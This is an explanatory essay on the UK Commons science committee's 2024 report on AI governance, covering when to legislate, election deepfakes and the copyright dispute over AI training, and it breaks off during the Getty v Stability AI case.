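# The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2024 final report on the governance of AI

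## What the report was and how it changed the twelve challenges

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* is a report by British MPs on how the United Kingdom should regulate AI. The committee published it on 28 May 2024, five weeks before a general election, and addressed it to whichever party won. The report proposes an answer to each of the "twelve challenges of AI governance" that the committee had listed in an interim report nine months earlier.

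The committee is a select committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines the spending, administration and policy of one government department, in this case the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), created in 2023. It can collect written evidence, question ministers and company executives in public, and publish recommendations. It cannot make law, and ministers are free to ignore its advice, but convention requires the government to reply to each report within about two months. This time the election intervened, and the reply took more than seven months.

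### The inquiry

The inquiry opened on 20 October 2022 and covered AI's effects on society and the economy, whether and how to regulate it, and the merits of the government's plans. UK Parliament's web page for the inquiry, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, gives the deadline for written evidence as 25 November 2022. Five days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI famous. Some submissions arrived after the deadline, and all the hearings took place in 2023, but much of the written evidence predates ChatGPT's release.

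By the end of its inquiry, the committee had received over 100 written submissions and heard 33 witnesses. Google, Microsoft, the Metropolitan Police, the actors' union Equity and the main digital regulators all gave evidence, and the last witness was the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan. Members also travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels. The committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. ChatGPT wrote the first paragraph after the MPs asked it for a 100-word introduction. They presented the result as a sign that the technology had become ordinary but was still not a perfect substitute for the usual way of doing things.

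The committee finished the report in a hurry. Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, called the general election on 22 May 2024. The next day five of the committee's eleven members met, all of them Conservatives, with Stephen Metcalfe chairing in place of Greg Clark. They agreed all 211 paragraphs, and the minutes record no vote. The committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, describes the report as the committee's last of the 2019–24 Parliament.

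### When to legislate

Both reports respond to the AI White Paper, a March 2023 policy paper setting out the Conservative government's approach. Ministers proposed no new regulator and, for the time being, no new law. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and get redress. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time.

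The committee never objected to relying on existing regulators, but in 2023 it disagreed with the government about timing. It wanted a short AI bill in the King's Speech of November 2023, which would set out the government's programme of laws for the coming session. That session would be the last before the election, and the committee reckoned that if ministers missed it, no law could take effect until late 2025. By then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone followed. In its press release for the interim report, the committee cited GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an example of an approach that had become established and hard to depart from.

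Ministers declined, and Donelan told the committee in December 2023 that "every Government will have to legislate eventually" but that a rushed law could be bad and stifle innovation. In a February 2024 document, the government went a little further and set out when it would impose binding rules on the most capable general-purpose models. It would do so only if existing safeguards were inadequate, ministers had found a targeted remedy, they doubted that all the companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and they concluded that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. Computer Weekly noted that the government had already conceded in the same document that voluntary measures would probably not match the risk from the most advanced systems.

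In the final report, the committee moved closer to the government's position. It dropped its demand for an immediate bill and instead advised the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if regulators, existing law and voluntary commitments prove insufficient (paragraph 33). In the next two paragraphs, it added new requests. It asked the government to specify the criteria that would trigger legislation, including measures of model performance and the computing power used in training. It also asked for a quarterly review, laid before Parliament, stating whether the criteria had been met.

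This proposal is useful because a published threshold would give Parliament something to check. Ministers would themselves judge whether each of the government's four conditions had been met, so without a threshold they could keep saying that the time to act had not come. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the EU's AI Act were precedents, since both attached duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The obvious objection is that any such number goes out of date as training methods improve, which is presumably one reason for reviewing it four times a year.

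At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI developers voluntarily agreed to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given pre-release access to the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to do the testing. The committee said this would be a major concern if true, and asked the government to name any company that had refused access. It did not ask whether one of the four conditions, doubt about voluntary commitments, had by then been met.

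The committee also complained that regulators had too little money. The government had announced £10 million to help them build up their knowledge of AI. Shared equally among the 14 regulators that ministers had asked for AI plans, this comes to about £714,000 each, which the committee calculated was 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. That comparison is little guide to what a regulator needs. Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, gave better evidence when she said that the Treasury had capped her budget in cash terms for years and that more work on AI would need new resources. Elsewhere, the report cites the National Audit Office's figure for the cost of i.AI, the government's in-house team for building AI tools, which was £101 million over five years, about ten times the sum for regulators. The committee asked the government to agree more funding with the regulators and to consider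 a levy on the industry.

### From twelve problems to twelve answers

In 2024 the committee kept all twelve challenges, with the same names and in the same order, but replaced the 2023 description of the problem under each name with a line stating what it thought should be done. The table paraphrases both versions. "Deployers" are organisations that put an AI model or tool to use, such as employers, insurers or police forces.

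| Challenge | The problem in 2023 | The answer in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bias | AI can bring in or repeat biases that society rejects | Developers and deployers must reduce the effects of biased data, not just admit to them |
| 2. Privacy | AI can identify people and expose their data to uses the public does not want | Adapt privacy rules to more capable AI, and balance protection against benefit |
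| 3. Misrepresentation | People can use AI to fake what someone did, said or believes | Hold to account those who make such fakes and those who let them pass |
| 4. Access to data | Few organisations hold the very large datasets that the strongest AI needs | Healthy competition and research depend on access to well-managed data |
| 5. Access to compute | Few organisations can get the computing power | Spread access to computing power more widely |
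| 6. Black box | Some models cannot explain their results, which sits badly with transparency rules | Accept that some models will stay unexplained, and check their outputs |
| 7. Open source | Open code may help innovation; closed code may concentrate power but make harms easier to regulate | Worry less about open or closed and more about a diverse, competitive market |
| 8. Copyright | AI tools use other people's work, and creators need rights they can enforce | The government should broker a deal based on licences |
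| 9. Liability | It is unclear whether developers or providers answer for harm that others do with AI | Government and regulators should help to settle this, not the courts alone |
| 10. Employment | AI will disrupt jobs, and policymakers must plan for it | Rely mainly on education |
| 11. International coordination | AI is global, so countries must develop the rules together | Cooperate where it pays, but doubt the case for a global regime |
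| 12. Existential risk | If AI might threaten human life, governance must protect national security | Keep the risk in view, but regulate mainly for present harms |

The committee described its answers as provisional, a "starter for ten" (the opening question in a British television quiz). Those on data and computing power are less firm than some others and closer to statements of principle. The paragraphs below them contain the actual proposals, which are a National Data Bank of anonymised public data, possibly including NHS and BBC material, and a study of whether to build a National Compute Cluster for researchers and start-ups. The committee also wanted the competition regulator to fine companies that abuse their market power, or to make them restructure mergers. It left the balance on privacy to each sector's regulator, which would have the power to penalise or prohibit a tool that fails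 to strike that balance.

Four of the other changes matter more.

The committee disagreed with one of its witnesses on the black box challenge. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, had told it in 2023 that treating future models as inevitably opaque was "a counsel of despair", and that society should demand explanations. In 2024 the committee instead told regulators to prioritise testing a model's outputs, while still trying to find out how the model reached them. One argument for this approach came from medical researchers in Birmingham, who had told the committee that doctors already use treatments nobody can fully explain, provided trials show them to be safe and effective. The analogy holds as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use and testers can get access to the model, which the AI Safety Institute was reportedly struggling to do.

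In 2023 the committee had described the open-source challenge as a trade-off in which publishing a model's code spreads power and knowledge, while keeping it private makes misuse easier to control. By 2024 it was treating the challenge largely as a matter of competition, and it took investment in both open and closed developers as proof of a healthy market. But a diverse market does nothing about misuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material online, had told the inquiry that offenders were generating such images mostly with open-source tools, and had asked for more oversight of models before release. The committee responded by asking whether the police and regulators had enough resources.

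The committee came closest to reversing its position on international coordination. In its 2023 text, it said that making AI rules "must be an international undertaking". A year later, it was unconvinced that a global regime was "either realistic or desirable". In between, the United States and the EU had each taken their own approach, which the committee saw as attempts to gain a competitive advantage. It still wanted the safety summits that began at Bletchley Park to continue, so that countries could discuss risk and share good practice.

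The committee endorsed the White Paper's description of existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, as "high impact but low probability". It said the national security services should assess the risk, with support from the AI Safety Institute, while regulators concentrated on harms already happening. "Low" is firmer than the evidence the committee cited, since an expert paper it quoted, written for the Seoul summit that same month, had found no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were. The committee added that governments should discuss the danger in international forums if it came to look more acute.

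### The promised law

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024, having promised in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for companies at the frontier of AI. The new government published its response to the committee on 10 January 2025. According to *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, ministers promised to consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation for the handful of companies building the most powerful systems, and to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. A written answer (UK Parliament, 2025) repeated the manifesto promise five days later.

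SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes the government as agreeing with the committee that AI needs its own law. The committee had asked only that the government be ready to legislate, so Labour was promising more than the report had recommended. The Conservatives would not be rushed into an AI law, the committee would legislate if the existing approach failed, and Labour would legislate for the top developers without waiting for a failure. All three left the everyday uses of AI mainly to existing regulators. They differed over how much evidence of problems a government should want before imposing binding rules on the few companies at the frontier.

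The rest of the response was more guarded. Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, another lawyer's summary, counts replies to 62 recommendations, and many of the replies list work already under way. Ministers promised funding to build up regulators' AI skills and help from a new Regulatory Innovation Office. On which companies had let the AI Safety Institute test their models, they said many of the details were commercially sensitive. None of the three summaries mentions trigger criteria or quarterly reviews. The government may have seen no need for a test of when to legislate because it had already decided to do so, but the promised legislation was then delayed, and Parliament had no agreed criteria for judging the delay.

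Whittaker expected the consultation in spring 2025. As of December 2026 there is still no AI bill, although two parliamentary committees called for an AI law during the year. Andy Burnham, now the Labour prime minister, wants international principles first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing dedicated legislation at home.

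Pressure had been building since the summer. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. A week later, Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the UK had still not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

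Burnham's case for urgency rests partly on a letter from the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He read from it on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. In the passage that Byrne transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. In 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had told readers not to think of AI as creating machines that can improve themselves. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Burnham's answer, an agreement among nations that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

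This is half right by the committee's reasoning. The committee had said that a sharper existential risk should go to international forums, and Burnham is taking it to one. But it had also doubted that a global regime was realistic, and had never suggested that a British law should wait for one. That doubt looks well founded so far. At the United Nations in September, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A British law could be a long way off if it has to wait for an agreement that includes the United States.

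The government may gain some powers over AI developers through a cyber security law. In October it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It would apply to the same developers as the promised bill.

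The government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026. In September, the committee returned to the name it had when the inquiry began, the Science and Technology Committee.

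## Deepfakes and the 2024 general election

The committee's misrepresentation challenge is mainly about deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. This was the most urgent part of the final report because an election was five weeks away. The committee wanted regulators to punish online platforms that were slow to remove deepfakes aimed at voters, but the platform duties that regulators would have needed to enforce were not in effect on polling day. Researchers who monitored the campaign found few deepfakes and no evidence that they had affected the result.

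### What the committee wanted, and the alternatives

The committee gave two examples of political deepfakes, both from November 2023. In an audio clip, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to call for postponing Remembrance weekend, when Britain commemorates its war dead. In a video, Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to promote an investment scheme. Both spread widely online. The Starmer video looks like a scam that used a famous person's image, so only the Khan clip is much evidence of a threat to politics.

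The committee also quoted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which thought the biggest threat was AI strengthening existing techniques rather than creating entirely new risks. The centre expected language models to fabricate content, realistic bots to spread it, and deepfake campaigns to become more advanced. If the centre was right, a rule aimed only at deepfakes would miss much of the problem, because false claims in plain text can do the same damage.

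The committee's main recommendation was that regulators should take "stringent enforcement action" against platforms that were slow to remove deepfakes meant to harm the democratic process, or that helped to spread them. This should include fines and personal liability for senior leaders. The committee also wanted a government campaign to warn the public about AI fakes. The government had just added a clause to its Criminal Justice Bill that would make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent, and the committee said the next government must bring in something similar if the bill ran out of time.

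There is a good case for holding platforms responsible. The people who make political fakes are often anonymous or abroad, while the platforms are easy to identify, earn money in Britain and control how widely a clip spreads. Speed also matters, because prosecuting a fake's maker months later does not help the candidate. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argues in its *Briefing political deepfakes* that in the last days of a campaign a correction may not reach the people who saw the fake.

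The Conservative government thought existing measures were enough and that the law already banned the most damaging lies, whatever technology people used to tell them. Its Defending Democracy Taskforce brought together government, the intelligence agencies and industry to counter foreign interference. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published in February 2024, listed the relevant laws. The Elections Act 2022 requires many online campaign adverts to carry an imprint naming who is promoting them, and makes it an offence to deceive people about how an election is run, for instance by giving them the wrong polling date. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, and the Online Safety Act 2023 gave platforms duties to deal with illegal content, including that offence.

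Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, later made a further argument against the committee in its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025). It warned that laws against misinformation would damage free speech and be open to political exploitation. The danger is greatest during an election, when the ministers who oversee the rules are also seeking votes.

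At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a group of companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X promised in a voluntary accord to use technology against AI content meant to deceive voters. The accord's advantages over a law were that it was ready before the year's main elections and that it covered both the companies whose tools can make deepfakes and those whose platforms can spread them, in every country at once. But it did not commit the companies to removing deepfakes, and nobody could fine a company that did too little. The committee cited the accord as a sign that companies accepted some responsibility, but still asked for penalties.

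Some researchers thought that the danger to elections was overstated. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, published a study of AI and elections on 29 May 2024, the day after the committee's report. According to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*, the researchers found AI-enabled interference in only 19 of 112 national elections. That proportion is too low to be a fair measure because the 112 included elections due later in 2024. Horton's (2024) *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* reported that the researchers still urged Ofcom, the online safety regulator, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and campaign finance, to act before July.

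### Did deepfakes affect the result?

The best evidence on the British campaign comes from the same Turing researchers, who followed it through June and July 2024. They identified 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, compared with 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). They found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected the results.

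In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told MPs in January 2025 that there was little misleading AI content compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with the message already. A deepfake of a politician you dislike may harden your opinion, but it is unlikely to change your vote.

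In The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), the Turing researchers wrote that members of the public, rather than foreign states, had made most of the viral fakes, and that many of the makers said they were joking or trolling. Foreign operations relied more on older methods, such as networks of automated accounts that posted thousands of comments to make an opinion look popular. One Russian-linked operation used chatbots to rewrite real news stories, but it often left its instructions to the chatbot in the published text, and few people engaged with the stories. This fits the National Cyber Security Centre's view that AI would mostly assist existing techniques.

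Stockwell describes the method behind the count of 16 as monitoring open sources that discussed uses of AI in the campaign. The researchers were therefore likely to find only fakes that somebody had already written about, and would mostly have missed clips shared in private groups. The count also doesn't measure persuasion. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many undecided voters saw each clip, where they lived and whether they changed their vote. Platforms hold some of this information. In a later report, in November 2024, the Turing researchers asked for a rule that would make platforms share data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

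Surveys suggest that more people came across deepfakes than the count implies. In an Electoral Commission survey after the election, around a quarter of voters said they had seen or heard one. A few clips may have reached a very large audience, or people may have been remembering older fakes, harmless parodies or genuine footage that looked odd. Self-reports are a poor guide here, since 46% of people in an Ofcom survey cited by Full Fact were unsure whether they had seen a deepfake. The Commission's figures for misleading information of every kind were much higher. It told a later inquiry that 61% had seen misleading claims about parties' policies and 52% about candidates.

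Deepfakes almost certainly did not decide who governed, because Labour won a majority of more than 170 seats. Their effect on individual constituencies is less certain, since Labour won Hendon by 15 votes and no study could rule out an effect of that size. The researchers who thought the danger overstated were right about 2024, but that is weaker evidence about a close election or one held with today's tools. Stockwell himself wrote in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025) that the tools had evolved rapidly since the 2024 election.

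The harm to people and to trust is better documented. Candidates who were the subject of viral fakes received more online abuse. People also made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, and Stockwell warned that more such cases could put women off standing. Carter reported in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that voters had mistaken genuine political content for AI. In one case, social media users wrongly decided that a Reform UK candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received abuse as a result.

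That case complicates the committee's idea of a public awareness campaign. People who constantly hear that anything might be fake may stop believing things that are true, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could exploit that doubt by calling it a deepfake. For a similar reason, Stockwell advised against too much negative speculation about AI. A campaign would probably do more good by teaching people how to check a clip than by telling them to be afraid.

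### Could regulators have done what the committee asked?

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but Ofcom first had to write codes of practice explaining how platforms should comply. Platforms' duties to assess and deal with illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025, more than eight months after the general election. Until then, Ofcom could not fine a platform under the Act for being slow to remove a deepfake. The Electoral Commission could enforce the rules on imprints and campaign spending, but had no general power to regulate the truth of political content.

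Some of the Act's criminal offences had been in force since January 2024. They made it a crime to send a knowingly false message with the intention of causing non-trivial psychological or physical harm, or to share an intimate image of someone, including a deepfake, without their consent. These offences apply to the person who posts the material, while the committee wanted to punish the platform that hosts it.

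The Conservative government had blurred this distinction in an answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Elections* page, which said that the Act "places new requirements" on platforms to remove illegal disinformation swiftly. Parliament had passed those requirements, but they were not yet in force. The committee acknowledged elsewhere in the report that Ofcom was still putting its new powers into effect, but it demanded enforcement during the coming campaign without explaining which power Ofcom should use.

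Even with every duty in force, the Act would have reached only some election deepfakes. In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2026), Samantha Dixon, a Labour minister, said that it deals with digital impersonation where it amounts to an existing offence. Her example was a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct before or during an election. That offence covers only personal character and conduct, so it leaves out many political lies. A fake of a candidate taking bribes might be illegal, but a fake of the candidate promising to abolish the state pension probably would not be, even though it could lose them more votes. Before the Online Safety Bill passed, ministers had dropped a plan to make platforms address content that is legal but harmful to adults.

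George Freeman, a Conservative MP, discovered this gap in October 2025, when a fake video announced that he was defecting to Reform UK. When he reported it, the Metropolitan Police told him that the video did not meet the legal test for a crime, according to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026). A politician can sue for defamation, but that is expensive and of little use against an anonymous account.

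The committee's demand for personal liability went further beyond existing law. Ofcom can now fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for breaching its duties. Managers can be prosecuted in far fewer circumstances, mainly when a company fails to give Ofcom information it has demanded or defies certain Ofcom orders about child safety, and not for leaving an election deepfake online. Fines for hosting illegal deepfakes became possible in 2025, but making managers personally liable for them would need a new law, which the committee did not request.

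### What changed after the election

The Criminal Justice Bill, including its new clause on sexual deepfakes, fell when Parliament dissolved for the election, as the committee had feared. Labour revived the idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers brought the offence into force in early 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on X, generated sexualised images of women. This is the clearest case of the law coming into line with the committee's advice on misrepresentation, though it took more than 18 months.

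The government offered less on political deepfakes. In its January 2025 response to the committee, it pointed to Ofcom's work on AI-generated misinformation, according to Whittaker. The platform duties did not take effect until two months later.

By then the committee, with new members and a Labour chair, Chi Onwurah, was investigating misinformation again. In July 2024 an attacker had killed three girls in Southport, and false claims about his identity had spread online before riots in several towns. In its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, the committee called the Online Safety Act "already out of date", partly because it did not deal adequately with generative AI (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation*, 2026). It asked for legislation on generative AI platforms and a new body to oversee digital advertising, which can make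 misleading content profitable. It also backed calls to extend the Act to misinformation that is legal. The committee was now asking the government to create powers that it had asked regulators to use in 2024, when they did not have them.

The government and Ofcom replied on 17 October 2025 that existing powers were enough, according to MLex's *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025). The government agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but refused to legislate on generative AI platforms, and Onwurah said she was disappointed, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport Style Attacks Without Action On Misinformation Warns Committee*. The law firm Wiggin noted that the response discussed the problems at length but promised little further action. MPs were still pressing for reform in May 2026.

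Before the May 2026 elections in England, Scotland and Wales, the Electoral Commission launched a pilot with a Home Office unit to find deepfake audio and video of candidates, as well as deepfakes that could mislead people about how to vote. The Commission can refer serious cases to the police and ask platforms to remove them (Eichler, 2026, *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*). This partly addresses the problem of speed, but a platform can refuse a request, at least when the material is legal.

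Exposure may also have grown. In polling that Cooke (2026) reported later that month, 16% of people said they had encountered political deepfakes more than five times, most often of the Labour and Reform leaders. This polling relies on self-reports, so it has the same weaknesses as the 2024 surveys.

The government's main opportunity to change election law is the Representation of the People Bill, which is now in the House of Lords. The bill includes changes to the rules on imprints, which show who is behind a post. At present, campaigners who are not parties or candidates and who spend below a threshold need no imprint on their unpaid online posts, as the UK Government's *Imprints* (2026) explains. Current law also does not require campaigners to disclose that AI has altered their content. Stockwell had recommended that digitally edited adverts carry a record of who edited them and how.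 Full Fact's *Protecting our democracy from the harms of misinformation and disinformation* calls for labels on campaigners' deepfakes. It also calls for the offence of making false statements about candidates to cover deepfakes explicitly, a gap that the Electoral Commission had pointed out.

On 30 November 2026, several peers called for a ban on AI fakes of politicians and candidates. Mortimer reported that the government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell whether content is AI-generated. That is a good reason not to make platforms delete every suspected deepfake, since they would delete genuine footage too, but a weaker reason not to prosecute people who set out to deceive voters. Freeman, for example, could have told a court that he had not defected, without any need for detection software.

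Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act bans creating or distributing an imitation of a political figure's image or voice that people are likely to mistake for the real person, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*. The ban covers fakes intended to mislead and exempts parody and satire. That exemption would be the hardest part of a similar British law to apply, because so many of the people behind the viral fakes of 2024 said they were joking.

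## Copyright after the failed talks on a code of practice

The copyright challenge is whether AI developers need permission to train models on other people's books, pictures, music and journalism, and whether they should pay. Talks between the technology and creative industries had already collapsed when the committee published its final report. The committee told the government to conclude the talks, and to impose a settlement if necessary. No government has done so. Labour proposed letting developers train on any work whose owner had not objected, then dropped that preference in March 2026 without choosing another option.

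### How training copies works

Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it. It protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas, so one journalist may report another's discovery in new words. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out where copying happens when a developer builds a model.

The developer starts with a dataset, often of billions of items. Some datasets, such as Common Crawl, contain copies of web pages, while others, such as LAION's, contain links to images with a description of each. The developer downloads the works, removes duplicates and unsuitable material, and converts the rest into numbers. During training, the model makes a very long series of predictions. A language model predicts the next word in a passage, and an image model predicts the random noise added to a picture. The training software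 keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions.

Downloading a work means copying it, so a developer who does this in Britain needs a licence unless an exception applies. Some developers have cited two exceptions, one for temporary copies that are an essential part of a technical process and have no economic significance of their own, and the other for data analysis for non-commercial research. Neither seems a good fit for a company building a commercial chatbot.

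The finished model is harder to classify. Google told ministers that its models store "learned relationships" between pieces of text and are not databases. Rights holders dispute this, and models do sometimes memorise what they were trained on. In the government's example, a model may still learn to reproduce a cartoon mouse that appears in many different pictures, even if the developer deletes every duplicate picture. The Publishers Association pointed to evidence of a model repeating text from a Harry Potter novel word for word.

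Whether the model itself is a copy matters because copyright is territorial. British law covers copying done in Britain, and the large developers told ministers that they train their models elsewhere, usually in the United States. They rely there on fair use, a flexible defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. By March 2026, claimants had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases over AI in American courts, most of them involving fair use.

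### The working group and the committee's proposal

In 2022 the Conservative government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large numbers of works. It would have let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose, including for profit, and the owner could not have opted out. Creators objected, and ministers dropped the plan early in 2023. They turned instead to a voluntary code of practice, meant to make it easier for AI firms to get licences while protecting rights holders.

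The Intellectual Property Office, the agency responsible for copyright policy, convened a working group that summer to agree the code. Its members came from the technology, creative and research sectors and included the BBC, the British Library, the Financial Times, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Stability AI. On 6 February 2024 ministers said that the group could not agree and that they would bring forward their own proposals.

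The talks probably failed because the two sides disagreed about what a code was for. Creators thought the law already required permission and wanted developers to start asking for it. Developers that trained their models in America and believed fair use covered the training had little to gain from promising to pay.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote in paragraph 185 that the existing position potentially gave developers "unlimited, free use of copyrighted material" while negotiations were stalled. Developers could wait because the delay cost them very little, even though it cost creators money.

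In paragraph 186 the committee asked the government to ensure the talks reached a conclusion. It thought a deal would inevitably include a payment for "past infringements" and a licensing framework for future use, and would very likely need a new authority to run it. If the parties would not agree voluntarily, the committee wanted the government to enforce a deal in co-operation with other countries.

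The threat of compulsion was a sensible answer to the bargaining problem, but the committee didn't specify who would be compelled to do what. The government could force developers to pay for the works they use but let creators refuse, or it could force creators to accept the payment too. An Indian government working paper proposed compelling both in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, a government-appointed committee would set the royalties, and owners could not refuse. Many British creators would hate this. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told ministers that consent must be "obtained, never assumed".

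### The opt-out

The Labour government inherited the problem and opened a consultation on 17 December 2024. The government set out four options and preferred the last, which resembled the EU's rule.

| Option | What it would do | Share of respondents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the law as it is | Developers need a licence unless a narrow exception applies | 10% |
| Strengthen copyright | Require licences in all cases, with measures to help owners enforce their rights | 81% |
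| Broad exception | Let developers copy any work they can lawfully access | Under 3% |
| Exception with an opt-out | The same, unless the owner has reserved the rights in a form that software can read | 3% |

Ministers received 11,520 responses. Most came from creators and rights holders, and many repeated or adapted template letters, so the 81% reflects how well the creative industries organised and is a poor guide to public opinion. The arguments are more informative than the percentages because creators and developers criticised the opt-out for opposite reasons.

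Creators said that an opt-out would not protect them. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella group, called opting out "impossible" for large volumes of work. A photographer can use a notice on her website to tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to access it, but the notice does not cover copies of her pictures on other people's sites. Some crawlers ignore such notices, and a site that blocks the wrong crawler may disappear from search results.

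Several developers preferred the broad exception to one that let owners opt out. They predicted that opting out would become easy, and that so many owners would do it that the exception would be worth little. OpenAI said the broad exception would give companies the legal certainty they needed before investing billions of pounds. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that developers would train on British works anyway, and that without an exception Britain would miss the economic benefit. Google instead supported a modified opt-out and an exception for research.

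The two predictions about the scheme cannot both be right. Ministers conceded that they did not know how many works would remain available, so they could not say whether their preferred option would help developers, harm creators or have little effect.

The Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament while the consultation was open, and opponents of the opt-out proposed amendments to it that would have made developers disclose their training material and applied British copyright rules to models trained abroad. The amendments failed, and the Act only required ministers to publish a progress statement, an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI. The assessment and the report were due within nine months of the Act's passage on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

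Ministers published both documents on 18 March 2026. They said that an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". They also declined to pursue the broad exception or extend copyright law to models trained abroad. They said they would gather more evidence and consider narrower ideas, such as an exception for scientific research that could not be used to generate competing music or pictures. The one legal change they favoured, on a side issue, was to remove copyright protection from works that a computer generates without a human author.

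Ministers also decided, for now, not to intervene in the licensing market or create a regulator, which ruled out the committee's plan for a government-brokered framework and an authority to run it. Much of the industry also wanted licensing deals left to the market, including UK Music, the British Copyright Council and the trade body TechUK, though creators also wanted the law to make developers disclose what they had trained on. Many creators mainly wanted help enforcing the rights they already had, whereas the committee had assumed they would welcome a state-backed deal.

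The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains some of the caution. It puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any of the four options and recommends none of them. It reports that the creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion. The first figure includes £62 billion from software and computer services, a category that contains many AI companies, but the remaining £84 billion is about seven times the AI sector's contribution.

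The case for helping developers therefore rests on how AI might benefit everyone else. Ministers quoted an estimate that adopting AI across the economy could add £55–140 billion to annual output in 2030. But nobody has worked out how much of that gain depends on British copyright law. A British company can use a model trained in California whether or not the same training would be legal in London.

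### Is training an infringement in Britain?

The committee assumed that developers had broken the law when it referred to "past infringements". They probably would have broken it if they had trained their models in Britain without licences. But the government knew of no frontier model training in British data centres, and copying in America is a matter for American courts.

No British court has ruled on whether unlicensed training infringes copyright. Getty Images v Stability AI might have tested the question. Getty, a picture library, accused Stability of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's images without permission (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*). Getty dropped the training claim late in the trial, having had to accept that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images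 (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. A later order by Mrs Justice Joanna Smith describes the dropped claims as "fought to closing submissions and then abandoned", the law firm CMS reports.

Getty continued with a claim of secondary infringement. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs.

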